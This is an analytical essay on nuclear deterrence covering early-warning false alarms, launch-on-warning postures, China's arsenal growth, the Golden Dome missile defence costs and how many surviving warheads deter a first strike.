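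Comparing satellite and radar data can also expose false alarms. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different sources to confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produced one ten-minute false alarm a year. If their faults were unrelated, the alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. The rule delays confirmation, because the radars detect the warheads later than the satellites detect the launch. It also makes it more likely that a real attack goes unconfirmed. If each system has a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack, and their misses are unrelated, both will detect it only about 90 percent of the time.

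### How the minutes are spent

The table below shows how little warning time is left for a decision. It allows four minutes for a satellite alert to reach a command centre, the upper end of an American estimate for China's system. The times for the radar alert, checking the warning and launching are assumptions.

| Minutes | ICBM seen by satellites | ICBM seen only by radars | Missile from a nearby submarine, seen by satellites |
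|---|---|---|---|
| From launch or first radar contact to impact | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Officers check it and reach the leader | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Order goes out and missiles leave their silos | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 17 | 5 | none |

In the last column, the missiles would need three more minutes than they have, even if the leader decided at once. A submarine missile can reach its target in ten minutes only if the target is fairly near the sea, and many silos are far inland. But submarine missiles are now accurate enough to destroy silos, so an attacker no longer has to wait for its ICBMs to arrive.

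Russia's position in 2026 lies somewhere between the first two columns, but outsiders cannot tell exactly where. Podvig's *Early warning* counts six launches of the new Tundra warning satellites since 2015 and lists four that may have been working in January 2026. Four should be able to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. At the end of December 2025, however, orbital data suggested that only one still worked, because the others had apparently stopped correcting their orbits. A few days later, Podvig published a post titled "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet".

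The radars are in much better condition, with 15 operating at 11 sites. If the satellites have failed, Russia would still detect a large missile attack, but it would have about as little time as Kristensen and colleagues described. Its leaders would also have no view of the launches to help them judge whether a radar alarm was a technical error. In an earlier history of the system, Podvig thought Russia would probably be unable to rebuild it. He was too pessimistic about the radars but may have been right about the satellites.

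### Why an empty silo deters

In the earlier scoring model, disarming a rival was worth +10 and full retaliation −100. If no missile would survive in its silo, but the victim has a probability *q* of launching in time, the attack is worth 10 − 110*q*. This falls below zero once *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. So launch on warning can deter an unprovoked attack even if it is unreliable, as long as the attacker believes *q* is above that threshold.

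Early warning deters less well in a crisis. A 50 percent chance that the victim launches in time deters only as well as 100 surviving warheads did in that model, so a leader who thought an enemy attack more likely than not would still strike first.

When a country's silos are very vulnerable, nearly all their deterrent value depends on *q*. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes a model in which at most two or three Chinese ICBMs would survive an American first strike, even if China filled all its new silos. The paper concludes that the silos add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China can launch while under attack and builds a stronger warning system.

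An attacker can try to reduce *q* by using weapons that are hard to detect. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers give off a much weaker infrared signal than ballistic missiles. The CSIS article adds that accurate American cruise missiles could be about as effective against Chinese silos as ballistic missiles. But cruise missiles are slow, and an attacker would need hundreds of them to arrive without anyone noticing the first explosions or the aircraft and ships that launched them.

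### What an alarm is worth

Launch on warning replaces the risk of losing the missiles with the risk of firing them by mistake. Unlike bombers, ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in a peacetime year is one in 1,000. Then about 99 out of 100 alarms will be false. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack within the week to one in ten, the chance of a false alarm that week is only about one in 500, so an alarm would be about 98 percent likely to be real.

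A sensible leader might therefore ignore an alarm in peacetime and act on an identical one in a crisis. Acting on it is dangerous if the leader has overestimated the chance of an attack. If the true chance that week was one in 10,000, the alarm that seemed 98 percent likely to be real would be about 95 percent likely to be false.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Simulated data from a test had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and recognised the mistake within about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

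A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the 0s with 2s. Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then about 200, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later.

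Neither alarm reached the stage at which officers would have brought the president into a conference to decide on a response. One story suggests that an alarm came closer. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call told him the alarm was false. The hour fits the June 1980 alarm better than the November 1979 one, which writers often cite but which happened in the middle of the morning in Washington. Even in this account, a launch would have required Carter to believe the report and order one.

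### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a launch from an American missile field, followed by four more. Its sensors had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Radars later detected no incoming missiles.

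Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig questions this in a 2022 post titled "Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983? It's complicated". Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for the radars. Podvig also holds that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. If so, the incident was much further from a launch than those accounts suggest. Soviet crews could fire their missiles within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos, but that does not mean that leaders planned to fire before anything had exploded. Relations with the United States were very bad that year, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

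On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that they thought might be a missile from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president to his military commanders, for the first time. The radars had shown within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

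This was the only one of the four alarms in which a national leader is publicly known to have taken part. Writers disagree about how close it came to a launch. Some call it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while others doubt that Yeltsin or his commanders ever believed a single rocket was an attack. Relations were fairly good at the time, so Yeltsin had strong reasons to wait.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would have stopped the alarm of 1983, but it would have helped less with the others. In 1979 and 1980 the computers that passed on data from working sensors failed, so officers had to check with each station separately. In 1995 a satellite might have confirmed what the radars saw, since there was a real rocket, but the operators needed to know what it was and where it was going.

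### Keeping command alive

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, a problem Wohlstetter included among his hurdles in 1959. An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might still hope to prevent retaliation by killing the enemy's leaders or cutting their communications. This would be a gamble, because the attacker could not test beforehand whether someone else could give the order.

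The United States reduced the danger by putting commanders in aircraft. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command post in the air at all times with a general on board, and it still keeps aircraft that can send launch orders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Delegation makes retaliation more certain if the president dies, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission.

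The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had switched it on:

1. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

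The paper's abstract calls Perimeter an automated launch system, but the paper defines such a system as one that can launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. Perimeter as the paper describes it does not meet that definition, because an officer still had to act. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in the project, reported that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it. The surviving evidence is mostly the recollections of former officials, which is enough to show that the design included people but not what their orders were.

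Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that his own death would not prevent retaliation. But it did not protect the missiles in their silos, so it was useful only if enough other weapons survived. Podvig said in 2026 that the system, also known as the Dead Hand, "never went away", so it apparently still exists.

Two American writers proposed in 2019 that the United States build something similar. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz with British members of parliament and the British public gave some support, though inconsistent, to the idea that automation makes nuclear threats more credible. Members of the public also thought automated threats more likely to lead to accidental use. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any country adopt such automation.

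### China's move towards launch on warning

For decades China stored its warheads separately from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack. Early warning was of little use then, because a few extra minutes could not have changed the response. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, attributes the recent expansion of the Chinese arsenal mainly to fears that American weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to strike back. A warning system would address part of that fear.

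The most detailed official evidence is in the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), which describes a Chinese capability called early warning counterstrike. China probably launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a real counterstrike would require. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles.

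Independent assessments are more cautious. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the 100 loaded silos. The Pentagon may be relying on intercepted communications or human sources, so the lack of confirmation does not mean its claim is wrong. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, ready missiles and command system for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet. Gorgoń cites their study as evidence that China's old model is ending but omits the finding that China does not appear to have adopted the new posture.

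The system is still fragile. China has an estimated three to five warning satellites, and Gorgoń argues that losing even one could blind the system. The Pentagon reports that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, which would be a serious problem for missiles that must launch within minutes. But Gorgoń also describes an exercise in which a missile brigade launched and dispersed its equipment one minute before the simulated enemy warheads arrived. That is impressive if true, but it leaves almost no margin for delay, and forces tend to perform better in exercises than in war.

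Chinese statements about launch on warning conflict. A 2013 textbook by the armed forces' Academy of Military Science says that China could launch after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way and before they exploded. It treats this as compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in 2019 that launch on warning violates that promise. The 2020 edition of the textbook drops the passage but stresses high alert and rapid launch. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, concludes from this and the new equipment that China is probably adopting launch on warning. She takes the omission to mean that China wants to be able to launch early without committing itself to it.

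How China would guard against false alarms is unclear. Korda thinks that its satellites and radars could confirm each other's warnings, as American and Russian ones do. Richter and Tom doubt that China requires such confirmation. They cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack. They also cite research on using AI to merge data from many sensors into a single assessment. Merging can make detection faster and more accurate, but officers may then be unable to tell whether two independent sensors agreed or one faulty sensor dominated the result. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a good reason to keep the data separate, because officers caught those errors by checking what each station had detected. Still, published engineering papers are weak evidence about secret launch rules. In 2021, a Chinese military newspaper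 cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, so at least some people in the armed forces know about the problem.

Cheng adds that China could mistake a conventional missile attack for a nuclear one. The United States might fire many conventional missiles at Chinese bases in a war over Taiwan, when Chinese leaders would already be inclined to assume the worst. She expects Xi Jinping to reserve the decision to launch for himself, because he has concentrated power and does not fully trust the military. This lowers the risk that an officer launches without permission, but any response then depends on reaching Xi in time.

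### Should American silo missiles stay ready to launch?

The United States can launch its 400 silo missiles within minutes of an order. Officials call this posture "launch under attack" rather than "launch on warning," and the president can also wait until warheads have exploded.

In *America's Strategic Deterrent*, Peters (2026) defends keeping the missiles ready because an attacker could not be sure of destroying them before they left their silos, and so might provoke the retaliation it was trying to prevent. He also argues that the silos force an enemy to commit many warheads. Without the silos, it could destroy the bombers and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. Cheng mentions another official argument, that if the United States took its missiles off alert, it would have to put them back on alert in a crisis. The enemy might see this as preparation for an attack or try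 to strike before it was complete.

Critics answer that the submarines at sea already guarantee retaliation, so the United States gains little by accepting the risk of a mistaken launch. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, argued on these grounds for retiring the silo missiles. Kristensen and colleagues worry more about Russia. They argue that better American warheads give Russian leaders a stronger reason to launch quickly, and that those leaders would have less time and worse information than an American president.

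Peters's argument about the number of warheads is his stronger one, but it does not depend on prompt launch. An enemy would need about 800 warheads to attack the 400 silos whether or not the missiles could launch within minutes, and American submarines would still have hundreds of warheads at sea. The United States could therefore plan to ride out an attack and keep most of its deterrent. The argument about a race to restore the alert is harder to dismiss, but it applies to physically disabling the missiles, for example by removing their warheads. A president could instead leave them ready and decide in advance never to launch on sensor data alone. An enemy could not be sure the president would keep to that decision, and in the simple model even a 9 percent chance of a launch would deter an unprovoked attack. Russia and China would give up more by adopting the same rule, because they usually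 keep fewer submarines at sea and depend more on their land-based missiles.

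## Does the conclusion hold for smaller arsenals and for three rival powers?

A disarming strike is much more plausible against a small nuclear force than against the American or Russian one. For most of its nuclear history, China probably could not have counted on being able to retaliate, and North Korea may still not be able to count on it. China's rise as a third major nuclear power complicates American planning, but even together, Russia and China have no known way to destroy the American submarines at sea.

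### The arithmetic of a small force

Suppose an attacker spreads 1,000 warheads evenly over an enemy's missiles, and each warhead has an independent 75 percent chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles under attack | Warheads aimed at each | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 250 |
| 500 | 2 | 31 |
| 250 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | practically none |

The smaller force starts with fewer missiles, and the attacker can also send more warheads against each one. The lower rows overstate the attacker's prospects, since warheads aimed at the same target can share faults and interfere with one another. The pattern still explains why Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* (2022) warns that a small arsenal could tempt a rival to try to destroy all of it in a single strike.

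The table applies only to missiles that the attacker has located, so a small force has to survive mainly by hiding. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of overlooking each of 50 missiles, it will miss five on average and has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding them all. With ten missiles, that chance rises to 35 percent.

### China's build-up

China relied for decades on hiding its nuclear weapons. In 2015 it had about 250 warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015), and hid them in tunnels and other military sites. Only about 45 of its missiles could reach American cities, with about 25 on mobile launchers and about 20 in silos.

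| | 2015 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | about 250 | about 600 |
| ICBMs | about 45 able to reach American cities | around 400 |
| ICBM silos | about 20 | more than 300 |

The 2026 warhead estimate comes from Kristensen and colleagues, who report that more warheads are in production. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) gives the Pentagon's count of ICBMs. Most of the silos are in three fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia (Wieninger, *China's Nuclear Rise*, 2025).

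Not all of these weapons threaten the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) assigns about 100 warheads to the DF-26, a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres. The Pentagon also believes only a little over 100 of the new silos contain missiles.

The new silos force an attacker to use far more warheads but save few missiles. Suppose the United States aims two W76-1 warheads at each silo, the silos can withstand 2,000 psi, and four in five American missiles work. An attack on the 20 silos of 2015 would use 40 warheads and leave about one silo intact. An attack on 300 new silos would use 600 warheads and leave about 13 intact. If a third of the new silos hold missiles and the attacker cannot tell which, about four missiles would survive, close to the two or three in the CSIS model.

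### Wu's case for uncertain retaliation

Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, asked how such an exposed force could have deterred anyone. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) sets a strict test for assured retaliation. Some weapons must survive and be usable even if the attack comes on an ordinary day without any warning. Wu lists four ways to pass:

- build a very large arsenal
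- keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea
- keep silo missiles ready to launch on warning
- keep mobile launchers moving at random

China did not meet this test. It relied on what the political scientist Devin Hagerty, writing about India and Pakistan, called first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker's leaders may hold back because they cannot be sure of destroying every weapon. Even imperfect concealment helps, because the attacker does not know how imperfect it is. Wu adds that each side tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while knowing its own weaknesses, which makes both more cautious.

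Wu accused Lieber and Press of assuming perfect American intelligence when they argued that the United States could disarm China. He also rejected the American political scientist Avery Goldstein's view that uncertainty about retaliation is enough to deter an attack, arguing that the chance of retaliation may be too low. His main evidence is from 1969, when the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China, which had tested its first bomb five years earlier. Wu argues that both superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the medium-range DF-3 missile. Chinese leaders did not become confident in their deterrent until about a decade later, when their missile units could launch independently.

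In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess China's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

The model is better evidence about whether warheads would survive than about whether they would deter an attack. The United States had no strong reason to attack China in 2000 or 2010, so the fact that it didn't does not show that a small chance of retaliation prevented it. The number of surviving warheads also matters, because two lower the attacker's score only from +10 to about +9 in the scoring model used earlier. With so few, uncertain retaliation deters only if the attacker's leaders agree with Bundy that one bomb on one city would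 be a disaster.

China's recent behaviour suggests that its leaders no longer accept a low chance of Chinese retaliation. They have built a larger arsenal, sent submarines on more regular patrols and moved towards launch on warning, which are three of Wu's four routes. They have also largely given up hiding their silos. In 2013 Wu wrote that Chinese silos were invisible on Google Earth, and that from China's perspective revealing their locations would weaken deterrence. Outside analysts found the new silo fields in satellite images during construction.

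Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American advances could push China to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force and appears to be moving towards launch on warning. Because the warning came before the build-up, it is better evidence for a defensive explanation than Chinese statements made afterwards would be. It does not rule out other motives, such as a wish to threaten limited nuclear strikes during a war over Taiwan. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, also judged that China was mainly trying to ensure its force could survive an attack, but she wrote before the silo fields came to light.

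### North Korea, India and Pakistan

North Korea is the most likely target for a disarming strike. It has perhaps 50 warheads and a small territory, and Lieber and Press list it as a country whose arsenal the United States might be able to destroy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that North Korea shows no interest in slowing its development of missiles and other delivery systems. Destroying every North Korean ICBM would protect American cities, but a single surviving short-range missile could still destroy much of Seoul.

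India and Pakistan have somewhat under 200 warheads each. If India aimed two at every target, it could attack at most about 90 sites and would have nothing left to deter China. Pakistan has even fewer warheads. Both countries have mobile missiles, and neither is known to have the sensors to track all of the other's launchers, so a disarming strike by either looks unlikely to succeed. However, missile flight times are so short that either government would have little time to correct a false alarm. In May 2025 Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted days. Neither country used nuclear weapons, but conventional attacks that deep could make a government fear for its nuclear forces.

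### Missile defence and the survivors

A missile defence that would be useless against a full Russian attack might be able to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 mainly because each worried that the other might strike first and then intercept the weakened retaliation. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States withdrew in June 2002, saying it needed protection against countries such as North Korea.

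The United States has built 44 ground-based missile interceptors in Alaska and California. In about 20 tests since 1999, interceptors have hit their targets a little over half the time. The crews knew a test was coming, and the targets did not use the full range of countermeasures available to Russia or China.

Decoys are the most troublesome trick. Most interceptors are designed to hit a warhead in space, where there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one. A balloon therefore follows the same path as a warhead, and an attacker can also put the real warhead inside a balloon. The atmosphere eventually strips the balloons away, but by then the warhead is only about a minute from its target.

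The table shows how many warheads would get past 44 interceptors if each interceptor had an independent 55 percent chance of hitting its target. The defender spreads its interceptors evenly and cannot tell decoys from warheads.

| Warheads launched in retaliation | Get through without decoys | Get through with four decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | practically none | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
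| 50 | 26 | 45 |
| 500 | 476 | 495 |

The same defence could stop almost all retaliation by a country with four surviving warheads but would barely reduce retaliation by one with 500. A fault shared by the interceptors would make even the top row less reliable than it looks.

*Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, defends a larger missile defence system on different grounds. If an enemy could threaten a few American targets with a few missiles, it might hope that Washington would respond mildly or negotiate. Against a credible defence, the enemy would need to fire dozens or hundreds, which would almost certainly bring a massive response. This is a good argument about limited attacks, but it does not address the worry behind the 1972 treaty that a defended country might strike first.

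Peters replies that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War and chose not to. But a rival can't rely on that restraint continuing. He also says the American withdrawal from the treaty did not start an arms race, and China's rapid build-up did come almost two decades later. However, in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to the withdrawal, and Zhang gives missile defence as one of the main reasons for China's expansion. Governments can use missile defence as an excuse for weapons they already want, but Peters's claim that history offers no support for the link is too strong.

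### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence, soon renamed Golden Dome. He said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. The official estimate later rose to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

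Most of the money would go to interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile while its engines were burning, before it released any decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby at launch. Satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so nearly all of them are too far away at any given moment. The CBO's design therefore needs 7,800 interceptors to engage just ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*.

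That is 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile. The orbital layer accounts for more than 60 percent of the total cost, or over $70 billion per missile. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of missiles, China could force the United States to spend another $70 billion by preparing to launch one more missile at the same moment as the others.

The programme's director told Congress that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems, as NPR reported in *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Mass production could make each interceptor cheaper, but it would not change the interceptors' orbits or give them more time to intercept missiles.

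The CBO's system could engage a full North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one, but a full-scale attack by either large power would probably overwhelm it, according to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*. Chinese retaliation after an American first strike might also be small. The four silo missiles in the earlier example would be within the orbital layer's limit of ten. If a submarine launched its 12 missiles at the same time, the total would be 16, leaving at least six for other layers.

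The orbital interceptors do not yet exist as a working system. The first phase has narrower aims, which Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) describes as deterring an attack meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. Protecting the leaders who would order retaliation strengthens the American second strike but adds little to a first strike.

By August 2026 Golden Dome had committed 90 percent of its funding to date, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). In November its deputy director said work was continuing on money already committed, despite a stopgap federal budget. The same month, a former Pentagon official warned in Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) that its cost, partisan disputes and its close association with Trump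 could lead a later government to cancel it. The CBO also said delays were possible because the United States has to replace shorter-range interceptors after the war with Iran, Army Times reported in *Trump's Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

Golden Dome therefore gives the United States no new ability to escape retaliation in 2026. China and Russia still have to plan for the system that might exist in the 2030s, because their own missiles and submarines take years to build.

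### Three powers without a treaty

The United States and Russia still have far larger arsenals than China. Rounded estimates, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, are as follows:

| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Deployed on long-range missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,700 |
| Russia | about 4,300 | about 1,700 |
| China | about 600 | disputed |

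SIPRI's estimate of at most 34 deployed Chinese warheads is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of silos loaded with missiles, unless many of those missiles have no warheads attached.

No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, which took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, or 800 launchers including those in reserve. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but later proposed that both countries keep to the limits after the treaty expired. Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but apparently did not respond formally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes reports that the two governments will keep negotiating, but predicts that both will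 deploy more weapons.

The quickest way for the United States to deploy more warheads is to put stored ones on existing missiles. In 2023 Lieber and Press estimated that it could add 400 warheads to its silo missiles and between 500 and 1,000 to its submarines at sea. Extra warheads on submarines would increase both the American ability to attack and the number of warheads likely to survive a first strike. Extra warheads in silos are less useful for retaliation because an enemy would have no more silos to destroy. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster, as the Arms Control Association reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

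### Two against one

Peters argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when there are three major nuclear powers, because any two could combine to achieve "first-strike superiority" over the third, even if neither could do so alone. He gives no weapon counts to support this.

Russia alone could aim two warheads at each of the 400 American missile silos. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 16 missiles would survive. If China supplied a third warhead for every silo, about three would survive. The two countries could also destroy the submarines in port and any bombers caught on the ground.

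This would leave the submarines at sea intact. Eight submarines with about 83 warheads each carry about 664 in total, roughly 50 times as many as the 13 extra silo warheads that China's help would destroy. To leave the United States with fewer than 200 warheads at sea, Russia and China would have to sink at least six of the eight before the submarines fired.

Cooperation helps the two countries track American submarines only if both are already very good at it. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of tracking any given submarine. Together they have a 19 percent chance of tracking that submarine, and less than one chance in 500,000 of tracking all eight. If each had a 50 percent chance, working together would raise the odds of tracking all eight from 0.4 percent to 10 percent. Nothing in the public record suggests that either country is close to 50 percent. They would also have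 to consider Britain and France, American allies that each keep at least one missile submarine at sea.

A coalition would weaken the retaliation against each member, because the United States would have to divide its surviving warheads between two enemies. An equal split gives 332 for each, well above the hundred or so that Lieber and Press consider enough to punish one country. But 332 warheads fall short of McNamara's standard if most are 100-kiloton weapons, since 332 of those would do about as much damage to cities as 70 one-megaton warheads.

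Peters's argument fits China better than the United States. China has about one submarine at sea, carrying a dozen or more warheads, so it may have to worry even if the United States were its only enemy. A hostile Russia would make its position worse, but the weakness comes from having so few hidden weapons rather than from the number of enemies.

### The third country

Lieber and Press think a joint Russian-Chinese attack on the United States is extremely unlikely because each government would have to share its most sensitive secrets with the other and trust it not to leak them or back out. They worry more about what planners call the "third man in" scenario, in which Russia attacks first and the United States uses most of its surviving weapons to retaliate against Russian forces. China can then threaten the United States, which has few weapons left. If American leaders foresee this, they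 may retaliate less, and if Russia expects this restraint, it may take greater risks.

The problem arises largely from the American policy of aiming only at military targets, which requires hundreds of surviving warheads for each enemy. Lieber and Press propose threatening cities after a catastrophic attack on the United States, which would take about 100 warheads for Russia and another 100 for China. They suggest that a total force of 1,000 warheads might be enough to guarantee that 100 survive. The submarines now at sea could carry out both threats. Two could fire at Russia while the other six stayed hidden with about 500 warheads. Attacking cities would be morally terrible, though Lieber and Press argue that retaliation against military targets would also kill millions of civilians, because many are in or near cities.

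CNAS's *Charting the New Nuclear Age* (2026) raises a different concern, using scenarios of simultaneous confrontations. According to a Russian-language summary by Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026), it finds that Russia and China could strain American forces even without cooperating, because separate crises would require the same aircraft, ships and attention. That could weaken the American position in a war over Taiwan or in Europe, but it would not help either country find American submarines.

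Peters's preferred remedy, a much larger missile defence, is poorly suited to the danger he describes. Russia and China together could fire more than a thousand warheads at American forces, but the CBO's orbital layer could engage only ten missiles at a time. Defending only the silos would be more practical, because the defence would need to save only some of them. Keeping one more submarine at sea would protect another 83 warheads without any need for missile defence.

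## How many weapons must survive to deter an attack?

Whether a first strike succeeds depends on how much damage the attacker is willing to accept. Suppose a strike destroys 95 percent of an enemy's 1,000 one-megaton warheads, and the other 50 reach the attacker's cities. That is fewer than the 200 delivered warheads that McNamara set as the standard for assured destruction. But an attacker like the United States would still lose more than a fifth of its people, according to later estimates that count deaths from fire.

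### Four schools

Lieber and Press describe four schools of thought in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, which Vieluf's *Review* summarises. The schools differ on how likely retaliation must be and how much damage it must do to deter an attack.

| School | Likelihood of retaliation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | Possible | Any nuclear retaliation |
| Minimum deterrence | Plausible | A few cities |
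| Assured retaliation | Nearly certain | A few cities |
| Assured destruction | Nearly certain | The attacker's whole society |

McGeorge Bundy is the best-known advocate of existential deterrence. As Avery Goldstein described the idea, a potential aggressor need not think retaliation certain or even likely, "only that it is possible". The best argument for this view is that an attacker would be risking its cities on secret intelligence that it could not fully check until it had attacked.

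Supporters of minimum deterrence want a small force that could plausibly get through. A magazine version of RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in February 1959, quotes their slogan that "you can't blow a man's brains out twice". They argued that if 500 hydrogen bombs can devastate the Soviet Union, it matters little whether the Soviets can reply with 5,000. The article dismissed this as an easy excuse for cutting the defence budget. *Minimum Deterrence*, a later critique, observes that for decades such proposals have put American needs far below the size of the arsenal at the time. This is a fair reason to doubt the proposed numbers, although McNamara's numbers had no firmer basis.

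Cunningham and Fravel call China's strategy assured retaliation, although Press says that China for years considered such assurance unnecessary. This approach is attractive because deterrence no longer depends on the attacker's doubts about whether its strike would succeed. Even if it executed the strike perfectly, it would lose several cities to retaliation.

The case for McNamara's standard, assured destruction, is strongest when the adversary's leader would accept the loss of several cities if the stakes were high enough. The standard also encourages large margins. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. The combined total is six times the 200 one-megaton warheads in his criterion.

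Press argues that governments have almost universally rejected the more relaxed views for their own forces. He says the United States and the Soviet Union always relied on assured destruction, and that Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea seem to agree. His argument is more convincing about the likelihood of retaliation than about its scale. The 40 or so 100-kiloton warheads on a British submarine would do only about as much damage to cities as nine one-megaton warheads.

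### Counting deaths from fire

Estimates in McNamara's time relied mainly on blast damage, which analysts extrapolated from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But heat from the much larger weapons of the Cold War also starts fires beyond the area of blast damage, and these fires can merge into a firestorm. Glaser and Fetter cite calculations from the 1980s that included fire, in which as few as 70 one-megaton weapons would kill 20 percent of the Soviet population and only 40 would kill 20 percent of Americans.

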